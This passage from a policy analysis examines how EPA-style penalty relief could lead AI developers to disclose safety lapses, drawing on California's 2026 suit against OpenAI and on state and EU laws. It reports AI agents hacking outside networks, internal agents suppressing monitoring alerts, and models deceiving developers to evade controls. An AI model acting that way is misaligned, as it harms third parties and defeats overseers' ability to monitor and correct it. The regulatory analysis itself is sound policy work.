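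According to California's complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents of losing control of its agents by the time of the lawsuit but had told the state of more than 80. The two counts may not use the same definition, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* says the larger number counts cases OpenAI reported itself, not confirmed attacks. Even so, if the figures are roughly right, OpenAI told the state but not the public about two-thirds of the known cases.

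The lawsuit also shows that a company's disclosures can be used against it. Attorney General Rob Bonta used OpenAI's own figure when he described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents. His complaint also cites an October report in which OpenAI acknowledged that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Coors had a similar experience when it gave Colorado its emissions study.

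OpenAI's position is weaker than Coors's because a victim had already exposed its most serious lapse and the state was investigating before it sued. EPA would also require cooperation for any relief, and the two sides disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. California accuses the company of stonewalling state investigations (CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026)). OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, that it had worked constructively with the state, and that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a challenge every major developer faces. No court had ruled on these disputes by mid-November.

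California had also been examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, but the November lawsuit named only OpenAI. The OpenAI case involved a far larger attack, so the difference may have nothing to do with how the two companies disclosed, although another developer might conclude from it that an early and complete report protects a company.

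### Lapses that nobody has disclosed

Someone published each of these cases, so they can't show how often developers don't disclose lapses. The gap between 27 and more than 80 gives a rough idea for one company, and it is known only because a state asked. The gap at other developers could be larger, smaller or zero.

Several of the known cases also came close to staying hidden. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's announcement, and Google's case became public only because a newspaper found out about it.

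The developers that reported lapses had looked for them or used a tester that did. A company that has reported nothing may have had no lapses, or it may never have looked. EPA has the same problem with firms that don't audit, but an inspector can visit a plant and look for a missing filter, whereas most of the evidence of an AI lapse is in the developer's own test records.

Searching those records takes a lot of work, because the lapses are rare. Anthropic found six bad runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that checked 1,000 of its runs at random would have about a 4% chance of finding any. If it found none, it could truthfully say that its review had turned up nothing.

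## How a similar incentive for AI developers could work

EPA can offer relief because it can impose penalties, and firms tend to take the offer when they think EPA might catch them. A regulator that wanted to copy the Audit Policy for AI developers would need penalties large enough that developers want to avoid them, and some way of finding lapses they don't disclose.

### The fines developers face now

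Chapter XII of the EU AI Act is the closest thing in AI law to EPA's approach. Under Article 99, national authorities can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for using AI in a way the Act bans. The maximum for breaking most other duties is €15 million or 3%. In setting a fine, the authority considers how it learned of the violation, in particular whether the company reported it, as well as whether the company cooperated, what it did to limit the harm and how much it gained. These factors are close to EPA's conditions, but Article 99 sets no fixed discount, so a company can't tell beforehand how much reporting a violation will reduce its fine. EPA changed its own discount from "up to 75%" to a flat 75% to remove that kind of uncertainty.

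Article 99 mostly concerns companies that make, sell or use particular AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta also make general-purpose models, for which the European Commission can fine them under a separate article. The European Commission's *Article 101* page gives a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent violations. The Commission weighs the nature, gravity and duration of the violation, and any commitments the developer made under a code of practice. Self-reporting isn't on this list, and although the Commission could still count it, since fines must be proportionate, a developer has no assurance that it will. The EU therefore promises to consider self-reporting by a vendor of hiring software, but not by the developers whose models broke into other organizations in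 2026.

The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. But it exempts most research and testing before a model's release, so it may not cover a lapse in testing an unreleased model.

In the United States, the fines come from California, New York and Illinois. These states regulate developers of "frontier" models, meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main fines apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, the laws reach any developer whose models people in those states can use. The law firm adds that only a handful of models exceed the computing threshold today, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027.

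California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) was the model for New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). New York's *S. 8828* rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
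| Deadline if people are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum fine, first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From 2028 |
| Credit for self-disclosure | None stated | None stated | None stated |

California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. New York originally set its maximum fines at $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*.

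All three laws penalize a large developer that doesn't publish or submit a required document, misleads the public about catastrophic risk, doesn't report a critical safety incident, or doesn't follow its own "frontier AI framework", the document that explains how it manages catastrophic risks. From 2028, the Illinois law also penalizes skipping the yearly audit.

Losing control of a model is not itself a violation of these laws. A developer whose agents break into another company's network has violated them only if it departed from its own framework, or if the event was a critical safety incident and it failed to report it. The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The theft of a model or a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, meaning a single event that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or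 to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Most of the 2026 break-ins would probably not qualify under the state laws, because nobody was hurt and the known damage was far below $1 billion. The strongest candidate is an incident OpenAI reported, in which agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, but a court would still have to decide whether that increased the risk of a catastrophe. The state laws therefore leave much for a voluntary scheme to cover.

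The fines also vary with the severity of the violation, so a state attorney general could already ask for less from a developer that came forward. According to a comparison of the three acts by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois act, and only the attorney general can seek civil penalties under California's. New York's attorney general also brings the suits for the fines in the table. Each attorney general could therefore create a version of the Audit Policy by publishing the office's settlement terms. EPA created its policy this way, without a new statute or regulation.

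### Safe harbors and voluntary pledges

A regulator can also reward a developer for inviting outsiders to check its work. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the first version of the bill offered civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model that a private body, chosen by the attorney general, had certified. In an April 2025 review of the bill, the law firm Pillsbury thought certification might give developers a defense in court and a better reputation. The policy analyst Dean Ball similarly proposed, in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier AI* (2025), that developers that opted into certification be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models.

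EPA's case against Colorado's audit immunity also applies here. The protection would have depended on a certificate issued before the harm, whereas EPA grants relief only after a firm has found, reported and corrected a particular violation. A certified developer that discovered a dangerous flaw would have had immunity for the harm even if it told no one. The verifiers would also have competed for customers, and a developer seeking immunity might prefer a lenient one.

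The immunity provision appears to have been removed as the bill moved through the legislature. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described a later version that would have created a state commission to write minimum standards and more demanding "advanced safety standards" for auditors to use. Governor Gavin Newsom approved the final text on September 9, 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Senator McNerney's office describes the law as a voluntary framework for establishing independent verification organizations, with rules on their expertise and methods. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. A developer that submits to verification gets an assessment it can show to customers and perhaps to a judge.

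*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes a different kind of safe harbor. It asks AI companies to promise not to sue outside researchers, or suspend their accounts, for testing models in good faith. This would complement penalty relief, because a developer has more reason to disclose its lapses if outsiders are free to look for them. Independent researchers found several of OpenAI's 2026 lapses.

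The White House accord of September 2026 adds few penalties that a regulator could waive. President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that breaks it owes no fine.

### How much the relief would be worth

Fines of $1 million are small compared with the other costs of admitting a lapse. Suppose a lapse will cost a developer $20 million in lost customers and lawsuits once it becomes public, whoever reveals it. If the regulator waives the entire fine, disclosing costs $20 million. The expected cost of staying silent is the probability of detection multiplied by the sum of the fine and the $20 million. The break-even formula from the economic models gives these results.

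| Fine the regulator waives | Where it comes from | Break-even detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | Maximum in California, and for a first violation in New York and Illinois | 95% |
| $3 million | Maximum for later violations in New York and Illinois | 87% |
| $10 million | New York's original maximum for a first violation | 67% |
| $30 million | New York's original maximum for later violations | 40% |
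| $600 million | EU maximum for a model developer with $20 billion in turnover (ignoring exchange rates) | 3% |

A developer that cared only about money would disclose under the state laws only if it was almost sure that someone would find out, but under the EU's maximum fine it would disclose even if it thought discovery unlikely. The Commission may never impose a fine that large, but the comparison suggests that it, unlike the state regulators, can threaten fines large enough for a reduction to encourage disclosure. However, its rules don't mention self-reporting by model developers.

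The $20 million may not be the same in both cases, though. If customers and courts treat a developer that concealed a lapse twice as harshly as one that admitted it, the break-even probability under a $1 million fine falls from 95% to 49%. For a large developer, the extra damage from being caught in a cover-up matters far more than any state fine. A relief scheme can widen that difference by giving developers an official record that they disclosed promptly.

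### What aviation and antitrust offer instead

Aviation regulators faced a similar problem, because the events they most wanted to hear about often broke no rule and so carried no penalty to reduce. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics in the United States have been able to report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes names before sharing the reports' contents, and the FAA may not use a report to punish the person who filed it unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it waives the punishment for a reporter who broke the rule unintentionally, filed within ten days and had no violation in the previous five years.

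NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System protects individuals, while the Audit Policy mainly protects organizations and can leave employees exposed. An engineer who left a test network open to the internet has good reason to say nothing, even if the employer has been promised leniency. NASA is also separate from the FAA, which punishes violations. The system has collected reports for five decades and turned them into safety alerts, which is good evidence that people will report if they feel safe. But because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports can't show whether mistakes have become rarer. EPA's disclosure counts have the same weakness.

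The FAA also accepts disclosures from airlines on terms much like EPA's, and one case shows how this can fail. In 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for fuselage cracks on dozens of planes, and an FAA inspector let it keep flying them for days afterwards. The next year the FAA proposed a $10.2 million penalty. An AI regulator could make the same mistake as the inspector if it accepted a report about an unsafe test system but let the developer keep using it.

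Antitrust regulators encourage cartel members to race to confess. Since 1993 the Justice Department has promised not to prosecute the first company to confess to a price-fixing cartel before an investigation begins, or that company's employees who cooperate. Companies that come second get no such promise. According to the department, leniency applications rose from about one a year to more than one a month after it adopted these terms. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller 2009) found that the number of cartels the department uncovered rose at first and later fell below its earlier level. This is what one would expect if the policy exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones, though nobody can count the cartels that remain hidden.

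Each member of a cartel knows that another could confess first, which creates a race to confess. Most AI lapses involve only one developer, so there is no such race. The tests run by Irregular in 2026 were an exception, because one fault exposed several developers at once and, by late July, each knew that others knew about it. But rewarding only the first developer to report would have been a mistake, because nobody had conspired and the regulator would want to hear from all of them.

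In 2004, Congress let companies in the antitrust leniency program pay only actual damages in private lawsuits, instead of the usual triple damages, if they also helped the victims. This incentive suits AI developers better than EPA's Audit Policy does. EPA never had the power to limit private damages. A legislature that wanted AI developers to disclose could limit punitive damages in the same way, while leaving victims free to recover what they lost.

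### What a scheme should cover

The EPA policy covers violations of statutes and permits, whereas AI developers write many of their own safety rules. The state laws make those rules binding, which gives a developer a reason to write vague ones. A developer that promises to search the records of every hacking test within a week clearly breaches its framework if it misses the deadline, but almost nothing would breach a promise of "appropriate monitoring". New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each subject, while California and Illinois require only a description of how it "approaches" them. A relief scheme could discourage vague rules by offering full relief only to developers whose frameworks contain limits that an outsider can check.

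The scheme should also accept reports of lapses that break no law. The regulator has no fine to waive in these cases but, like NASA, it can promise not to use the report as evidence if it later investigates something else. Google decided it did not need to announce its models' break-ins because its safety checks had worked. Under an aviation-style scheme, it could have reported the useful details without admitting wrongdoing.

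Mandatory reporting complicates the offer of penalty relief, but EPA has already solved most of the problem by granting relief for violations that a firm had to report, as long as it found them voluntarily. A developer that searches its records on its own initiative, finds a critical safety incident and reports it within 72 hours has obeyed the reporting law, but its report may prove that it broke its own framework. In Illinois the report goes directly to the attorney general, who can sue over the breach. Without relief for the breach, developers have to supply the evidence against themselves. They will probably still report obvious disasters, but they may interpret "critical safety incident" as narrowly as they can.

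Relief for a late report is harder to justify. EPA is generous to firms that file overdue chemical reports because the information is still useful. A 72-hour report is meant to let the authorities respond while a model may still be outside the developer's control, and a developer that knowingly delays the report defeats that purpose. The scheme could waive the fine for a breach of the framework but never for knowingly missing a reporting deadline.

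EPA gives full relief only for systematic discovery, so an AI scheme would need to define it. A search that is too small costs little and finds nothing. Anthropic's 2026 review found about one bad run in 23,500. At that rate, a developer would have to check roughly 70,000 runs at random to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. The rule could therefore require developers to run an automated search over all test records and have people read the suspicious ones. This seems practical, since Anthropic identified suspicious runs among its 141,006 on the day it began to look. A lapse that someone noticed by chance would earn 75% relief, as it does under EPA's policy.

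### When the clock starts

The EPA policy gives a firm 21 days to disclose a violation, starting when anyone working for it has reason to suspect one. New York and Illinois give AI developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that one occurred. California gives them 15 days from discovery. If a developer never reads its test records, the deadline for reporting an incident that appears only there never starts, and the state laws don't penalize the developer for failing to look.

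An AI developer's monitoring software may flag a dangerous run weeks before a person reads the alert, which raises a question EPA never had to answer about when the disclosure clock should start. If it starts with the alert, developers will have an incentive to make their monitors less sensitive, because every false alarm would start a clock. If it starts when a person reads the alert, they will have an incentive to leave alerts unread. A workable rule might start the clock when a person sees the evidence or seven days after an alert that the developer's own system rated as serious, whichever comes first.

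A firm may not be able to finish a full investigation before a short deadline. EPA lets a firm report that it "may have" broken the law, and all three states allow an amended report. An AI scheme could set a 72-hour deadline for a brief notice and a 21-day deadline for a complete account. The developer should also send the notice to any organization the model attacked, because that organization may need to change its passwords the same day.

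The deadline for disclosure should run from when the developer or one of its contractors first learns of a problem, as it does under the EPA policy. In some evaluations, testing companies see the records first, and a developer could otherwise delay its deadline by asking them not to report what they find.

The developer must also report the lapse before the regulator or a victim exposes it. In the 2026 cases, Anthropic looked for lapses because OpenAI had announced one. If news about one developer disqualified the others, the news most likely to prompt a search would instead discourage it. News coverage should therefore end a developer's eligibility only if it is about that developer's own lapse.

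### Serious harm and repeated lapses

EPA's policy denies penalty relief for violations that caused serious harm and for those that may have endangered health or the environment. Read broadly, a similar rule for AI would exclude the disclosures a regulator most needs, such as a report that a model escaped its limits but did no damage, because these warn of what might have happened. It would be better to exclude only violations that caused actual harm, such as death, injury or large financial loss to others, and to leave near misses eligible for relief.

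The objection is that a developer could come close to causing a catastrophe and pay no fine. The regulator can limit that risk by refusing relief to a developer whose managers knew about the danger and accepted it, as EPA does for crimes. It could also exclude events that are still dangerous when the developer reports them. *The Frontier Act* (2026), a federal bill from Representative Trahan's office, offers a possible test by defining "imminent catastrophic risk" as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending. A developer facing such a risk needs help and orders from the government first, and its fine can be decided later.

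EPA's rule on repeat violations counts them by facility, and an AI developer has no equivalent of a facility. If the regulator counted by model, the count would reset with each release. Counting by cause across the whole company makes more sense, so that leaving a test network open to the internet is the same violation whichever model is running. EPA's three-year period seems long enough for an industry that replaces its models so often.

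Like EPA, an AI regulator should also count lapses disclosed together as one. Otherwise a developer that searched all its records and found six bad runs would look worse than one that stopped after finding the first. But a forgiven lapse should still count as a first violation, so that the next one is subject to the $3 million maximum in New York and Illinois.

### The gain from releasing early

EPA usually makes a firm pay back the economic benefit it gained from a violation, even when it waives the rest of the penalty. For an AI developer, the largest gain from a violation is likely to be time. If a developer skips a test its framework requires and releases a model two weeks early, it may win customers who would otherwise have signed with a competitor that ran its tests.

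State fines cannot recover a gain of this kind. Even the smallest developer subject to them has revenue of more than $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine for a first violation is less than one day's revenue. Article 99 lets the EU's authorities consider financial gain when setting fines, but Article 101, which covers model developers, doesn't list it. Estimating the gain would also be much harder than pricing a missing filter, because nobody knows how many customers the developer would have won two weeks later.

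The regulator could instead take away the time a developer gained by skipping a test. To qualify for relief, the developer would have to withdraw the model, or stop selling it to new customers, until it had completed the test and fixed what it found. This would remove most of the advantage without anyone having to calculate it. It would also be expensive for the developer, so the break-even formula predicts that developers will readily disclose a missing document but hesitate to disclose a skipped test on a model that is earning money. An AI regulator would have to find those skipped tests itself. EPA has the same problem with delayed pollution controls and has not solved it.

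### Publication and security

California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from public-records laws. CalMatters (2025) reports that California will share its reports with legislators and the governor, possibly after removing what companies call trade secrets. The public will get a yearly summary without company names, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. EPA, by contrast, generally expects to release disclosures soon after it receives them.

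California's legislature justified the exemption by arguing that the reports could contain information that threatens public safety. For example, a detailed account of how a model escaped a test system could help someone attack a similar system. A developer that could report confidentially would also avoid the $20 million cost of disclosure in the earlier example, so even a $1 million waiver would make disclosure worthwhile.

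Secrecy would have been harmful in 2026, however, because OpenAI's announcement prompted the search that probably led to the warnings to other developers. If OpenAI had filed a confidential report in California instead, the other developers might have learned of the problem from an anonymous summary the following year.

The regulator can release the information in stages. It could keep the first notice confidential, warn other developers about the technical fault within days, and require a public account once the developer has corrected the problem or after 90 days, whichever comes first. The delay would protect systems that are still vulnerable, but the developer would still face bad publicity. Some developers will stay silent for that reason, and the scheme has to accept that, because other companies would learn very little if every lapse were kept secret.

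An exemption from records laws also doesn't stop a report from being used in court. Illinois and New York bar private suits under their acts, but victims and the state can still sue under other laws. California's attorney general has already quoted OpenAI's own figures against it. A regulator could reasonably promise not to base a claim for fines on a qualifying report. EPA's experience with the states suggests that the regulator should not go further and hide the underlying facts from people harmed by the lapse.

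### Outside auditors and inspectors

The studies of the Audit Policy suggest that firms disclose more when inspectors monitor them. The three state laws don't create inspectors who visit developers and read test records, so enforcement depends mostly on what developers submit and employees reveal. The Commission has more power because it can fine a developer that withholds documents or refuses access to a model for evaluation.

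EPA can't inspect hundreds of thousands of sites, but an AI regulator would have only a few companies to watch. The difficulty would be the volume of records at each company. A small team with the right to run its own searches of those records could therefore raise the chance of detecting violations more than a similar number of inspectors could at EPA.

Illinois's yearly audits come closest to this. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. Wilson Sonsini describes this as the first such requirement in the country.

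EPA gives no relief for lapses found in an audit that the law requires. If Illinois followed that rule strictly, developers would get no relief for lapses found in the yearly audit, which is probably the right result. They should still get relief for lapses that they found and reported before the auditor arrived. The coming audit would then, like a scheduled inspection, give developers a reason to search their own records first.

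Auditors also need independence from the companies they check. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The credits paid for a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. OpenAI controlled the budget and, as Fortune reported, the period under review. This doesn't show that METR went easy on OpenAI, and its report was unflattering. But a state that grants relief based on an audit should set the budget and review period itself and recover the cost through fees. New York and Illinois already charge large developers for the cost of running their laws. California won't have to certify its verification organizations until January 2028, so it has time to settle these rules.

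Employees could expose more problems than auditors do. California and Illinois protect staff who work on critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation. Both states also require large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to the person who used it. New York's act does neither. A relief scheme should borrow EPA's whistleblower rule, under which a firm cannot get penalty relief if an employee goes to the government first. An internal complaint would start the developer's time limit for disclosure, and ignoring it would put the relief at risk.

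### A hypothetical disclosure in Illinois

Suppose a developer with annual revenue of $10 billion promises in its framework to run every hacking test on a network with no internet connection. In March 2028, its monthly search of test records flags a run from February. An analyst finds that a contractor had left a connection open for six days and a model had used it to enter a hospital supplier's database and copy 300 customer records. Nobody was hurt, and the model did nothing to deceive the developer.

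This is not a critical safety incident under the Illinois act, so the act does not require the developer to report it to the state. But the developer has broken its own framework, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. In this example, the attorney general would ask for $600,000, given the severity, and the state has adopted the terms proposed above.

Day 0 is the day the analyst reads the record. By day 3 the developer sends the state a short confidential notice and warns the hospital supplier. It stops all tests on the contractor's network, searches every other run that used the network, and finds nothing more. It files a full report by day 21. By day 60 it has rebuilt the network, had an outside tester confirm that no connection remains, and committed in writing to check each new test system before use. It publishes its account that day, without the technical details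 of the break-in. The contractor's mistake saved the developer almost nothing, so the state has no gain to recover.

| How the lapse comes to light | Fine |
|---|---|
| The monthly search finds it, and the developer meets every deadline | $0 |
| A contractor's employee notices it by chance, and the developer meets every deadline | $150,000 |
| The developer finds it but sends its first notice on day 30 | $600,000 |
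| The yearly auditor finds it first | $600,000 |
| The same fault recurs within three years | Up to $3 million, with no relief |

The $600,000 is about half an hour's revenue for this company. If publicity costs it $20 million whether it discloses or is caught, disclosure is cheaper only when the chance of detection is at least 97%. If being caught in a cover-up would instead cost it $60 million, that threshold drops to 33%.

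At that level, the yearly audit can determine whether the developer has reason to report. An auditor who searches a random half of the year's test runs has an even chance of including the bad one, and the published report would then reveal both the break-in and the developer's silence, so the developer would do better to report in March. If the auditor reads only the framework and a sample of 1,000 runs, the chance of exposure is close to zero, and the $600,000 waiver gives the developer almost no reason to come forward.
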